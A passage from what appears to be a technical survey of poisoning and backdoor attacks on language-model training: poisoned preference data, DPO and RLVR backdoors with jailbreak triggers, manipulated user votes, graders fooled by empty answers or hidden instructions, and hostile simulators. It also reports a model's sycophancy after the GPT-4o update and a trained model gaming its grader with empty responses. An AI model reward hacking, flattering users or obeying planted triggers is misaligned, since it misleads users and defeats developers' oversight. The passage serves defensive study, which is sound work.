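Someone who supplies a public preference dataset can write both responses and the label. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that adds complete comparisons to make a model mention a particular company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably. The attack needs no trigger. A language model wrote the poisoned responses, which closely resembled the originals but included the chosen name. The researchers added 3,500 comparisons to 349,000 from Stanford Human Preferences, whose labels come from Reddit votes, and 2,000 to the 44,000 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, increases of 1% and 4.6%.

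The poisoned reward models scored the attacker's response above the one people had originally preferred in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset and on whether the mention was favourable. They did as well as before on ordinary comparisons. The language model, FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, then went through three rounds of best-of-N, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each round, it generated 32 responses to every prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest.

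Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of responses with the desired mention grew from round to round and reached at least 10%. Of the 24 combinations of dataset, name and attitude, 18 succeeded. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, the model praised the chosen name in at least 95% of its responses, even when the prompt was unrelated. An attacker might regard that as a failure, because the praise would be so easy to notice. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they appeared in at most 3% of responses.

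Writing the responses helps this attacker with the problem that limited Rando and Tramèr's attack. The developer also used the preferred responses for supervised fine-tuning, so the language model learned to write the attacker's responses before the reward model scored them. The poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reward model then reinforced each other. In nearly all the successful cases, the reward model preferred the poisoned response at least 82.8% of the time. Every attack succeeded when the model mentioned the name as the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its samples after supervised fine-tuning.

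This suggests that taking the data for the two stages from different sources could be a defence. The researchers approximated this by letting a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's responses. It picked few that mentioned the name until most of the available responses did. They did not then train the language model on those choices, so the test shows what a clean reward model would select in a given round, but not how a pipeline with separate data would behave.

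### Poisoning DPO

The evidence is mixed on whether DPO is easier to poison. It might be, because DPO trains the language model directly on the poisoned comparisons, so the model doesn't have to find the rewarded behaviour for itself. But when Pathmanathan and colleagues repeated the trigger attack on the same harmlessness data with three models of about 7 billion parameters, DPO also needed 4% to 5% of the comparisons to be poisoned when these were chosen at random.

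The difference appeared when Pathmanathan and colleagues chose which comparisons to poison. They first trained a model on clean data, then poisoned the comparisons on which it most strongly favoured the correct response. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data was then enough. Similar selection hadn't helped attacks on full RLHF, and they suspect that its two-stage structure protects it.

Their results for Llama 2 are less clear-cut than the headline figure. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5. After two passes through the data, the model with 0.5% selected poisoning averaged 2.09 and the one with 5% random poisoning averaged 2.93. Selected poisoning matched or overtook random poisoning only after four or five passes. On the researchers' other measure, the score from a clean reward model, 5% random poisoning remained more effective throughout. Selection does make each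 poisoned comparison more effective, since 0.5% random poisoning did almost nothing, but "0.5% instead of 5%" overstates the gain for a model that trains briefly.

Selection also requires access that few annotators have. The attacker needs the full dataset and a trained copy of the target model, or of one that responds similarly. The most useful comparisons for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma. But Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top comparisons, so an attacker could sometimes use one open model in place of another.

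More recent work tries to limit how much any one comparison can affect training. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate in advance how far flipping each label could shift the gradient, then drop or weaken the comparisons with the most potential influence. The method doesn't have to identify the false labels, but it needs an upper limit on the number of flips, and dropping influential comparisons distorts training even when nobody has attacked. The guarantees cover log-linear models, and the method has had only preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones.

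### Having different people write and rank

The attack that Rando and Tramèr describe depends on the same person writing the triggered prompt and judging the responses to it. A footnote in their paper suggests having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the responses. Bai and colleagues had not explored this because a single annotator per prompt had worked well. Rando and Tramèr did not test the idea or calculate its effect.

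Suppose an attacker writes 5% of the prompts in a dataset of 42,500 comparisons, each with a trigger. If he also ranks the responses, all 2,125 triggered comparisons have flipped labels. If the developer instead sends each prompt to a randomly chosen other annotator, and a share f of these rankers work with the attacker, only a share f of the triggered comparisons get flipped labels. When f is 5%, that is about 106, against roughly 2,019 honest labels that train the reward model to ignore the trigger. In the balance formula, p among triggered prompts drops from 100% to f, so the reward model keeps scoring the safer response higher as long as f is below one half. Writing more triggered prompts doesn't help the attacker, because honest rankers judge most of those too.

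This assumes that honest rankers are always right. If an honest ranker picks the safer response with probability a, the safer response gets a share (1 − f)a of the labels, and the attacker wins once that drops below one half:

$$f>1-\frac{1}{2a}$$

| Honest rankers pick the safer response | Share of colluding rankers needed |
|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 50% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 63% | 21% |

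The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's workers and researchers agreed, which isn't the same as accuracy but shows how much the margin could shrink. Honest labels may also contain errors that all point the same way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. Some annotators may also misreport on purpose without being part of a plot. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers labellers who misreport to bring the final model closer to their own beliefs. A developer would have to count them in f if they wanted what the attacker wants.

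Random assignment is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. On many crowd-work sites, people choose their own tasks, so an accomplice can recognise the attacker's prompts by the trigger, rank those and skip the rest. If 5% of rankers collude and each is 20 times as likely as an honest ranker to take a triggered prompt, the colluders will label about 51% of the triggered prompts. Multiple accounts cause a similar problem, because a seemingly independent ranker may be the person who wrote the prompt.

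The calculation also gives every comparison the same influence, which the work on DPO contradicts. If flipped comparisons have on average three times the influence of honest ones, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. And the calculation assumes that the attacker needs to reverse the reward model's preference. RankPoison only shifted a preference that the honest annotators weren't concerned with, and it made responses a third longer with 5% of the labels.

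Having different people write the prompts and rank the answers doesn't stop a malicious prompt writer who can get honest rankers to prefer the response he wants. If his triggered prompts call for an answer that includes a brand name or a long explanation, honest rankers may choose that answer on its merits, which makes the attack a clean-label one. This wouldn't work well for a universal jailbreak, because honest rankers would rarely prefer the harmful response. A malicious ranker can still use a trigger that honest writers supply, such as a common word. *GREAT* (2025) studies RLHF backdoors that also respond to triggers absent from the training data, so an attacker may not need the trigger's exact wording.

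The best experimental support for separating prompt writing from judging is indirect. In tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues, an attacker who could add a trigger to the prompts needed to poison 4% to 5% of the data to make a model harmful. An attacker who couldn't change the prompts needed 25%, even with selected comparisons, and the researchers concluded that protecting prompts from tampering matters. But the second attacker had no trigger at all, whereas under separation the trigger would still be in the data, with mostly honest labels.

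OpenAI divided the work this way for much of InstructGPT's data, though not necessarily for security reasons. Contractors ranked responses to prompts that mostly came from customers. This arrangement costs little when a developer already employs separate rankers. It isn't possible when a chatbot's users rate its responses to their own prompts, because the person rating the response also wrote the prompt.

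## User feedback on answers the model wrote itself

Suppose the shop puts its reply-writing model on its website as a chatbot, lets customers vote each answer up or down, and trains the next version on the votes. KTO can use this feedback directly, since it needs only a prompt, a response and a vote. The customer supplies the prompt and the vote, and the shop's own model writes the response.

Developers may see user feedback on a model's own answers as the safest training data an outsider can contribute. A chatbot has many users, so honest votes should outweigh a few dishonest ones. Preference training is often thought to adjust how a model answers in certain situations without teaching it anything new. Users who can't write the response also seem able only to encourage or discourage what the model already does.

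### What the prompt's author can do to the response

Users can choose what a response says even though the model writes it, for example by putting a sentence in the prompt and asking the model to repeat it. This is why Biba's integrity rule gives a response no more trust than the text the model read before writing it.

KTO's training formula depends on the prompt, the response and the vote, but not on who wrote the response. A response that a user got the model to produce therefore has the same effect on the weights as an identical response that someone typed, if the prompt and vote are the same.

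*LLM Hypnosis*, a July 2025 MIT study revised and retitled in April 2026, tested an attacker who, like any ordinary user, can only prompt the model and vote on its answers. The attacker writes a prompt that leads the model to give either a false claim or a normal answer, then upvotes the false claim when it appears and downvotes the normal answer otherwise. The attacker wants the next version of the model to repeat the claim to everyone, including people who ask a plain question. The researchers tried this with facts about invented animals, fake financial news and code that omits a security check.

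An attacker may not need to vote on answers. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes poisoning by users who supply only prompts, which is possible because developers collect user queries for alignment training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, for example, used prompts from customers.

### Whether the effect stays with the prompt

Steering one response isn't enough for the attacker. The vote enters the training data with the steering prompt, so the model might learn to repeat the claim only when it sees a similar prompt.

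To measure the most damage poisoned records could do, the MIT researchers also tested an attacker who could write directly into the training data. When 200 of the 2,000 training records were poisoned, this attacker succeeded on 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open questions. The multiple-choice questions about facts offered the false claim alongside one ordinary answer, so guessing would have scored 50%. The open questions are the more convincing test because the model had to produce the claim without seeing it. GPT-4o scored each answer, giving up to 0.7 for repeating the claim and up to 0.3 for subtler signs of its influence. A total of at least 0.4 counted as a success, so subtler signs alone, such as a vague change of tone, were not enough.

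The two percentages come from different training settings. For the open questions, the researchers used a lower learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing under KTO. In a real pipeline the developer chooses these settings, so an attacker couldn't count on them.

*LLM Hypnosis* reports that a few hundred poisoned votes had measurable effects on the model, even on prompts without steering text, like those an ordinary user would write. In the coding test, a few hundred votes made the model more likely to write insecure code, while its general abilities stayed largely the same. The model also learned "facts" about animals that don't exist, which is evidence against the idea that preference training can only refine what a model already knows.

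The toy model from earlier shows why an ordinary user should still find it harder to train in a false claim than someone with direct access. The probability of the claim is σ(q + s), where q is the weight on the plain question and s is the weight on the steering text. Suppose q starts at −4, so the plain question produces the claim about 2% of the time. An attacker with direct access can add records that pair the plain question with the claim. If each record raises q by 0.1 × (1 − σ(q)), 100 records raise the probability to about 82%.

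An ordinary user has to add steering text to get the claim. If the steering text's effect, s, starts at 4, the claim appears half the time, and each upvoted response raises both s and the question's own effect, q, by 0.1 × (1 − σ(q + s)). After 100 votes, the question alone produces the claim only about 7% of the time. The steering text already makes the claim likely, so each vote does less to strengthen the link between the question and the claim. A real model could generalise much better or worse than this, but some effect on the plain question remains.

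A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't guarantee shallow effects either. The mapping that DPO relies on implies that fully optimising a reward with a penalty of weight β multiplies the odds between two responses by

$$e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where Δ is the difference in their rewards. At a β of 0.1 and a difference of 1, that factor is about 22,000. A response that was 10,000 times less likely than the alternative becomes about twice as likely. Preference training does start from what the model can already produce, as the low-risk argument assumes, but the model can produce a great many things that it almost never does.

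The experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* were small, and all of them used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. The first version covered two factual prompts, four false headlines and one security flaw, and used only KTO. The revision added a DPO replication at the same poisoning rates, so the findings depend less on one algorithm but still come from a single model.

The researchers also simulated the feedback pipeline. Software assembled the records and assigned the votes, so the study measures the effect of training on such records once a developer has accepted them. It doesn't measure how often a commercial chatbot would comply with the prompts, or how many records a provider would discard. The researchers acknowledge that providers may already have filters that stop the attack. They informed the major providers, but little is public about how those companies handle votes.

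### Leaking other contributors' questions

A hostile user may want to learn what other people typed rather than change the answers they get. Furukawa and Oprea tested whether one contributor to a model's training data could make the model reveal questions that other contributors had supplied. Such questions may contain private details, or a company may have paid a lot to collect them. The experiments use supervised fine-tuning and involve no votes, so they apply to any developer who trains a new model on a chatbot's logs.

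The attacker knows roughly what the model is for, but not which base model the developer started from, and sees only the text the finished model produces. The poisoned records train the model to write questions like those in its training data. The researchers count the share of other contributors' questions that the model reproduces almost word for word in at least one output.

A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, fine-tuned on about 5,000 mathematics questions, leaked 2.38% of them (about 120) without any attack. With 50 poisoned examples, about 1% of the set, it leaked 8.84% (about 445).

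This was one of the stronger results. Averaged over four models and two datasets, 50 poisoned examples raised the rate from 1.8% to 4.3%, though the rate fell in one of the eight model-dataset combinations. An attacker can raise the rate further by collecting more outputs. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on mathematics, with 100 poisoned examples, collecting ten times as many outputs raised the rate from 6.5% to 19.3%.

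Furukawa and Oprea also compared contributors who submit whole examples with contributors who write only prompts to a hosted chatbot. The second group had to ask the chatbot for the questions as well as the answers. With 100 poisoned examples, the models revealed these shares of other people's questions:

| Training data | Model | No poisoning | Whole examples | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
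| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% | 6.48% | 2.96% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31% | 2.77% | 2.50% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38% | 8.44% | 3.49% |
| Mathematics | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.85% | 4.47% | 2.75% |
| Mathematics and coding | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.19% | 1.28% | 1.86% |
| Mathematics and coding | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.90% | 6.07% | 2.14% |
| Mathematics and coding | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.84% | 2.59% | 2.76% |
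| Mathematics and coding | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.21% | 5.53% | 1.87% |

Contributors who wrote only prompts increased the leak in every row, but usually by much less than contributors who submitted whole examples. The average increases were 0.7 and 2.9 percentage points, respectively. Removing contributors' direct control of the response therefore seems to remove about three-quarters of the effect.

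That estimate is rough because the two kinds of attacker also used different questions. Those who submitted whole examples used questions from the same dataset as the honest contributors, which a real outsider might struggle to get. The others used questions from Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Furukawa and Oprea suggest that these may have been repetitive or of a different kind. Some of the gap may come from the quality of the questions rather than who controls the response.

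The smallest differences in the table may also be noise. For Llama on mathematics with 100 whole examples, the paper gives 2.77% and 3.18% in different places, and that 0.41-point gap is larger than the 0.19 points that prompt-only contributors added for the same model.

The attack did worse on a dataset that mixes financial questions with general instructions. There, 100 poisoned examples raised the near-verbatim rate for Llama and Mistral but lowered it for both Qwen models. The questions in that dataset are short, about 12 tokens on average, and the models could already produce similar ones before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell a leaked question from one produced by chance.

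The extra leakage caused by poisoning is of little use to an attacker who wants to copy a model's skills. Furukawa and Oprea trained copies of the target models on extracted questions and the targets' answers to them. Poisoning raised one measure of the copies' similarity to the reference answers only from 30.3 to 31.0 in one test and from 27.9 to 28.5 in another. But the quality of the copy makes no difference to a contributor whose private question leaks.

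Leaving the prompt out of the loss protects fairly well against this attack. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, it cut the leak after poisoning from 6.48% to 1.70%, compared with 1.19% for a model trained the same way on clean data. The protection is incomplete because the attacker's questions are in the response field, which counts towards the loss, so the model still learns to write questions on request.

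### How much other users dilute an attack

Adding honest data didn't reduce the leak rate in Furukawa and Oprea's experiments, which suggests that a popular chatbot's many honest users wouldn't protect it. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 100 and increased the rest of the dataset from 2,500 to 10,000, which cut the poisoning rate from about 4% to 1%. The leak rate went from 6.8% to 7.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and from 6.0% to 6.3% for Llama on the mixed dataset. Because the attacker had more contributors to steal from, the number of leaked mathematics questions rose from about 170 to about 750.

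*PoisonBench* (2024) is more favourable to the dilution argument. It tested two types of attack on preference learning, across 21 models and eight scenarios, and found a log-linear relationship between an attack's effect and the poisoning rate. On the usual reading, the effect falls by a fixed amount each time the rate falls by a factor of ten. An attack that moved some measure by 60 points at a rate of 5% and by 40 points at 0.5% would still move it by 20 points at 0.05%. Dilution would work, but a developer would need far more honest data than if the effect fell in proportion to the rate. Larger models weren't inherently more resistant, so a developer can't assume that a larger model will make up for having too little honest data.

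The two findings are compatible. Furukawa and Oprea diluted their data only fourfold, too little to reveal a slow decline. They also used whole submitted examples and supervised fine-tuning. Neither study shows what effect a few hundred votes would have among tens of millions.

*LLM Hypnosis* only partly fills this gap. It reports that the attack still worked when the poisoned feedback was mixed with sets of ordinary feedback that were orders of magnitude larger. However, the revised experiments mainly used poisoning rates of 10%, 30% and 40% in sets of 1,000 to 5,000 records, and at those rates honest records outnumber poisoned ones by at most nine to one. *LLM Hypnosis* describes this setting as realistic for an unprivileged attacker, but one person would rarely cast a tenth of the votes on a large public chatbot. One person could easily cast a tenth of the 2,000 votes that a small firm's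 support chatbot might collect in a year.

Whether a per-user limit would help also depends on whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned records or a fixed share of the data. The strongest result for direct access used 200 poisoned records, which happens to equal InstructGPT's cap on prompts per user. If a fixed number like this is enough, a single account could supply every record, whereas an attacker who needs 10% of a million votes would need 500 accounts under the same cap.

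The subject of the honest votes probably matters more than their number. As with a trigger phrase, honest records about other subjects don't weaken a false claim. Users often ask about interest rates, and their votes for accurate answers would counteract a fake headline about a central bank, but hardly anyone asks about an invented animal. Some real subjects are similarly obscure, such as a small company, a little-known person or a rarely used piece of software. An attacker may cast most of the votes on such a subject, even on a chatbot with millions of users.

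### Honest votes and the 2025 sycophancy rollback

Dilution also depends on the other votes being good. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as trying to please users in harmful ways, by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Votes from ordinary users probably contributed to the problem.

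OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and the company changed the system message late that night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. Changes to how the model used fresh data and remembered its users may also have contributed. OpenAI published no experiment that separates these causes, so it is unknown how much of the problem came from the votes.

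A small calculation shows how combining two useful signals can have this result. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while users' votes favour the flattering reply by 0.8. If the votes have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply gets the higher reward only while

$$0.4(1-w)>0.8w$$

which means that w must be below one third. Above that, reinforcement learning favours flattery, although nobody has cast a dishonest vote and the main signal still prefers candour. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights.) More voters wouldn't help, because a liking for flattery is a shared error, which averaging doesn't remove.

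OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its standard behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The measurements from such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. If users prefer flattery, training on their votes produces a more flattering model, which then does well in a trial that counts their votes.

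In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from three days earlier, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may correct for people who enjoy flattery at first and regret it later. It would help less with a user who deliberately votes for a false claim, because his satisfaction, even long-term, is not evidence of whether the claim is true.

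## Automatic graders and training environments supplied by others

A shop that distrusts its customers' votes could train its model on a verifier's scores instead. But someone still has to write the verifier and give it something to check. Training this way relies on four things, which may come from four different suppliers:

| Part | In the shop | What a hostile supplier controls |
|---|---|---|
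| Verifier's code | The program that compares the verdicts | Which responses earn a reward |
| Reference answer | "Negative" | Which answer counts as correct |
| Task prompt | The instruction and the review | Everything the model reads before it answers |
| Environment | A simulated order system where the model practises refunds | What happens after each action the model takes |

Whoever writes the verifier's code can reward anything, so most developers would see why they should write or read that code themselves. The other three look more like ordinary data, so it is tempting to accept them from outside sources.

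### False reference answers

A false reference answer is the closest thing in this kind of training to a false label, but how much harm it does depends on the task. In the earlier example, three "Negative" verdicts on the kettle review got +0.58 each and one "Positive" verdict got −1.73. If the stored answer is wrongly "Positive", the rewards become 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the same formula reverses the signs, giving −0.58 to each "Negative" and +1.73 to the "Positive".

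A false reference answer to a mathematics problem will often have no effect on the model, because if none of the four attempts matches it, every reward is 0 and no attempt differs from the average. It does harm only if the model sometimes gives that same wrong answer.

### Hostile tasks with an honest verifier

*Backdoors in RLVR*, from April 2026, reports an attack in which the attacker contributes only tasks, each with a correct reference answer, and does not change the verifier. The aim is a universal jailbreak backdoor, as in Rando and Tramèr's attack.

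The attack works even when the verifier grades correctly, because a verifier for mathematics checks only the final answer. If the answer is right, training makes the whole response more likely, including anything else the prompt led the model to write.

The researchers added 200 poisoned tasks to about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming problems, so the poisoning rate was between 1.5% and 2.4% of the final set. These are the attack success rates for the mathematics task:

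| Model | Before training | Trained on clean tasks | Trained with 200 poisoned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

The poison had almost no effect on ordinary performance. Llama3-8B scored 38.1% on mathematics tests after training with the poisoned tasks and 37.9% after training without them. Its safety score on prompts without the trigger was 22.1% with the poison and 22.6% without. Training without the poison also lowered that score, from 27.6%, so a developer who noticed the decline could attribute it to ordinary training.

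The average 73% loss of safety reported in the paper's summary is hard to reconcile with its detailed results. Across all five models and three kinds of task, the average success rate after poisoning was 69%, a rise of 55 percentage points.

Those figures are higher than the model's compliance rate on a single attempt, because it had eight attempts at each harmful request and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. If a model complies with probability q on each attempt, the reported rate is 1 − (1 − q)⁸. If all requests were equally likely to succeed, Llama3-8B's 75.7% would correspond to about 16% per attempt, and its original 9.0% to about 1%.

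Some of the increase also comes from the trigger text itself, which works as a weak jailbreak on a clean model. Averaged over three benchmarks, unpoisoned Qwen2.5-7B complied with 14% of harmful requests without the trigger and 23% with it, compared with 65% for the poisoned model. The attacker also had an advantage with Llama3-8B, because the researchers chose the 200 tasks by testing candidates on Llama 3 models, and the attack was much weaker without careful selection. The Qwen and Mistral results are better evidence of what an attacker could do to an unfamiliar model.

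The attack's success rate stayed about the same when the researchers varied the amount of ordinary data and kept the number of poisoned tasks fixed. This fits the toy model described earlier. At least at these sizes, the attacker seems to need a fixed number of poisoned tasks rather than a fixed share of the data.

The researchers also compared training methods on Qwen2.5-3B, using only poisoned data. With 200 examples, supervised fine-tuning produced a slightly stronger backdoor than training with verifiable rewards on requests like those in training (78.8% against 68.9%). But on quite different tests, involving harmful agent tasks and dangerous code, the backdoor learned from verifiable rewards succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the supervised one. RLHF was the hardest method to poison, as Rando and Tramèr's results would suggest.

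However, this attack may be easier to spot than theirs, because harmful requests look more out of place in a set of mathematics problems than in a safety dataset. The triggers are also long, which the researchers admit makes them easier to detect, and the method doesn't yet work for tasks such as sentiment classification. They tested only small models, though one was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on which success rose from 22.5% to 84.2%.

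### AI graders that accept empty answers

Fixed rules often miss correct answers written in an unexpected form. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rule-based checker was right on only 67% of a public test of answer-checking, while the best language models scored about 95%. This is a good reason to use a language model as the grader, which receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and judges whether the response is correct.

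The researchers discovered a problem with their grader, Qwen2.5-72B, when one of their training runs collapsed. The responses of the model being trained had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of stock opening phrases with no solution, but the grader was marking them correct.

They then gave several graders ten nearly empty responses, such as a punctuation mark or a phrase announcing a solution, to questions from five datasets:

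| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained by the researchers | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

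The first column barely predicts the other two. Qwen2.5-72B was about as accurate as GPT-4o on ordinary answers but accepted empty ones more than four times as often. A developer who chose a grader for its accuracy could easily have chosen one that was poor at rejecting empty answers.

Reinforcement learning favours whatever the grader rewards, so the developer's own model can end up writing responses that a hostile person might have chosen, even though no outsider attacked this pipeline. Suppose a grader marks real attempts correctly but accepts 67% of empty responses. A model that solves 40% of its problems then earns an average reward of 0.40 by trying to solve them and 0.67 by submitting empty responses. The incentive to submit empty responses is greatest on hard problems, where real attempts earn the least.

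Voting did not reliably fix the problem. When the researchers had the grader reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance of empty responses fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the original Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Five verdicts from one model are likely to share the same mistake.

Hiding the question from the grader worked better on mathematics. On school-level problems it cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where a grader often needs the question to judge the answer, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. The most effective remedy was retraining the grader with 20,000 examples of answers cut off after their first sentence and marked wrong. All the untreated graders in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Accuracy on ordinary answers would be poor evidence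 of that, however.

### AI graders that follow instructions in the text

A grader can also go wrong by following instructions in the text it is judging, which can't happen with an empty response. In a training pipeline, the grader's verdict then becomes a label or reward. The best measurements of this problem come from schools, where students have an obvious motive to manipulate their grades.

*"Important You should give me full credits!"* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which a student adds text to an answer without knowing the question, marking scheme or grading model in advance. The researchers tested three kinds of added text on five graders, using 30 questions with 100 real student answers each. On average, the grader gave the altered answer a higher mark than the original 56.9% of the time.

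Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted two of the three kinds of attack, each of which succeeded less than 10% of the time, but was vulnerable to the third, which imitated a series of generously marked answers. This text looks like the marked examples that teachers often give graders to show the standard they expect, and it doesn't need to contain a command.

The 56.9% figure counts any increase, however small, and some increases would have happened anyway if a grader's marks vary from one run to the next. The size of the increase is more informative. After the researchers added a warning to GPT-5-mini's instructions, one kind of attack still succeeded 54% of the time, but the average gain was only about 10% of the marking scale. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same kind of text lowered the average mark slightly.

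*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports larger gains for an unprotected grader. An instruction inserted into exam essays raised their marks by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with gains for individual essays ranging from 2 to 16 points.

Defences reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Li, Filippov and colleagues ran a separate filter over the answers before grading and assumed that each answer it caught would get its original mark. The imitation-example attack still succeeded between 15% and 23% of the time, depending on the grader. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 15 attacks on 12 models in which changing only the grader's prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

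A person checking the material might not see an instruction hidden in it. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) describes prompts hidden in exam PDFs that influence the models reading them. If a developer inspects only the visible page but passes the whole file to a grader, the label can depend on text the developer never checked.

In the shop's pipeline, the grader would read the customer's complaint as well as the model's reply, so a customer could address the grader without writing any part of the reply. What this achieves depends on how training uses the marks. Suppose a sentence in the complaint adds the same amount k to the mark of every reply. In training that compares each reward with the group's average, k cancels out:

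$$(r_i+k)-(\bar r+k)=r_i-\bar r$$

A general request for high marks would therefore have no effect unless it pushed every reply to the top mark, which would leave the model with nothing to learn from that complaint. An instruction would still affect training if it made the grader favour one type of reply, or if it appeared in only some replies because the model copied it or a contributor wrote it. A gain of 24% of the scale, the average for the essay graders, could put a worse reply ahead of any reply that would otherwise have beaten it by less than that.

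None of these studies trained a model on scores from a misled grader. But the collapsed training run shows how much a grader's mistakes can change a model. A developer who uses AI to select or label contributed examples would face the same risk even without reinforcement learning.

### Simulators built by someone else

Robots and game-playing agents often learn in a simulator, which receives an action and returns what the agent observes next. The developer can calculate the reward separately, in trusted code. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* whether a hostile simulator could still plant a backdoor if it could neither see nor change the reward.

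It can, because an action's reward depends on what happens next. If R is the developer's reward rule and T gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, the expected immediate reward is

$$\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')$$

The simulator's supplier controls the transition function T. Suppose a robot earns 1 for crossing a junction safely and 0 for crashing. In an untampered simulator, waiting leads to a safe crossing 90% of the time, and accelerating does so 30% of the time. If a tampered simulator cuts the success rate for waiting to 20% whenever a certain mark is visible, the robot learns to accelerate when it sees the mark, even though the reward rule is still correct.

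Rathbun and colleagues put the trigger in 1% of time steps on three simulated control tasks, and the trained agents took the attacker's action 92% to 98% of the time when they saw the trigger. On four Atari games, the attack succeeded 98% to nearly 100% of the time with triggers in 0.3% of time steps. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents performed about as well as unpoisoned ones.

They also prove that, under mild assumptions, an agent that learns the tampered simulator perfectly will perform the honest task optimally and still take the attacker's action whenever the trigger appears. Better training therefore wouldn't remove the backdoor, and good performance on the task wouldn't be evidence that the agent has none. The developer may also have no clean data for comparison, since all the data comes from the simulator.

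The researchers then moved two agents onto real robots. With the trigger present, one drove into another robot at a junction and the other turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying. These runs were demonstrations, and the success rates of 92% and 93% for the two tasks come from simulation. The researchers believed they were the first to show such a backdoor on real hardware, but *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) had reported backdoor attacks on a real robot a month earlier.

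None of this work involved language models. A model that practises refunds in a simulated order system depends on its environment in a similar way, since the system determines which actions lead to a completed refund. The system also returns text that the model reads, which gives the supplier a second way to influence the model. It is unknown how easily a language model would pick up a backdoor from such an environment.

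### Platforms that change the labels

A developer can collect honest labels from trusted staff and still train on false ones if the training software alters them. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) studied a hostile platform that finds comparisons on a chosen topic in a customer's data and swaps the preferred and rejected responses. The platform works normally on other topics, so a customer whose data doesn't cover the chosen topic would see nothing wrong.

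In their test, the customer wanted to reduce hate speech. Of 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's public data, about a quarter contained hate speech, according to the platform's classifier. The platform flipped some or all of those labels, and the researchers measured the reward models' accuracy on ordinary test data:

| Targeted labels flipped | Share of the whole dataset | DistilBERT reward model | GPT-2 reward model |
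|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | about 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | about 12% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | about 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | about 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

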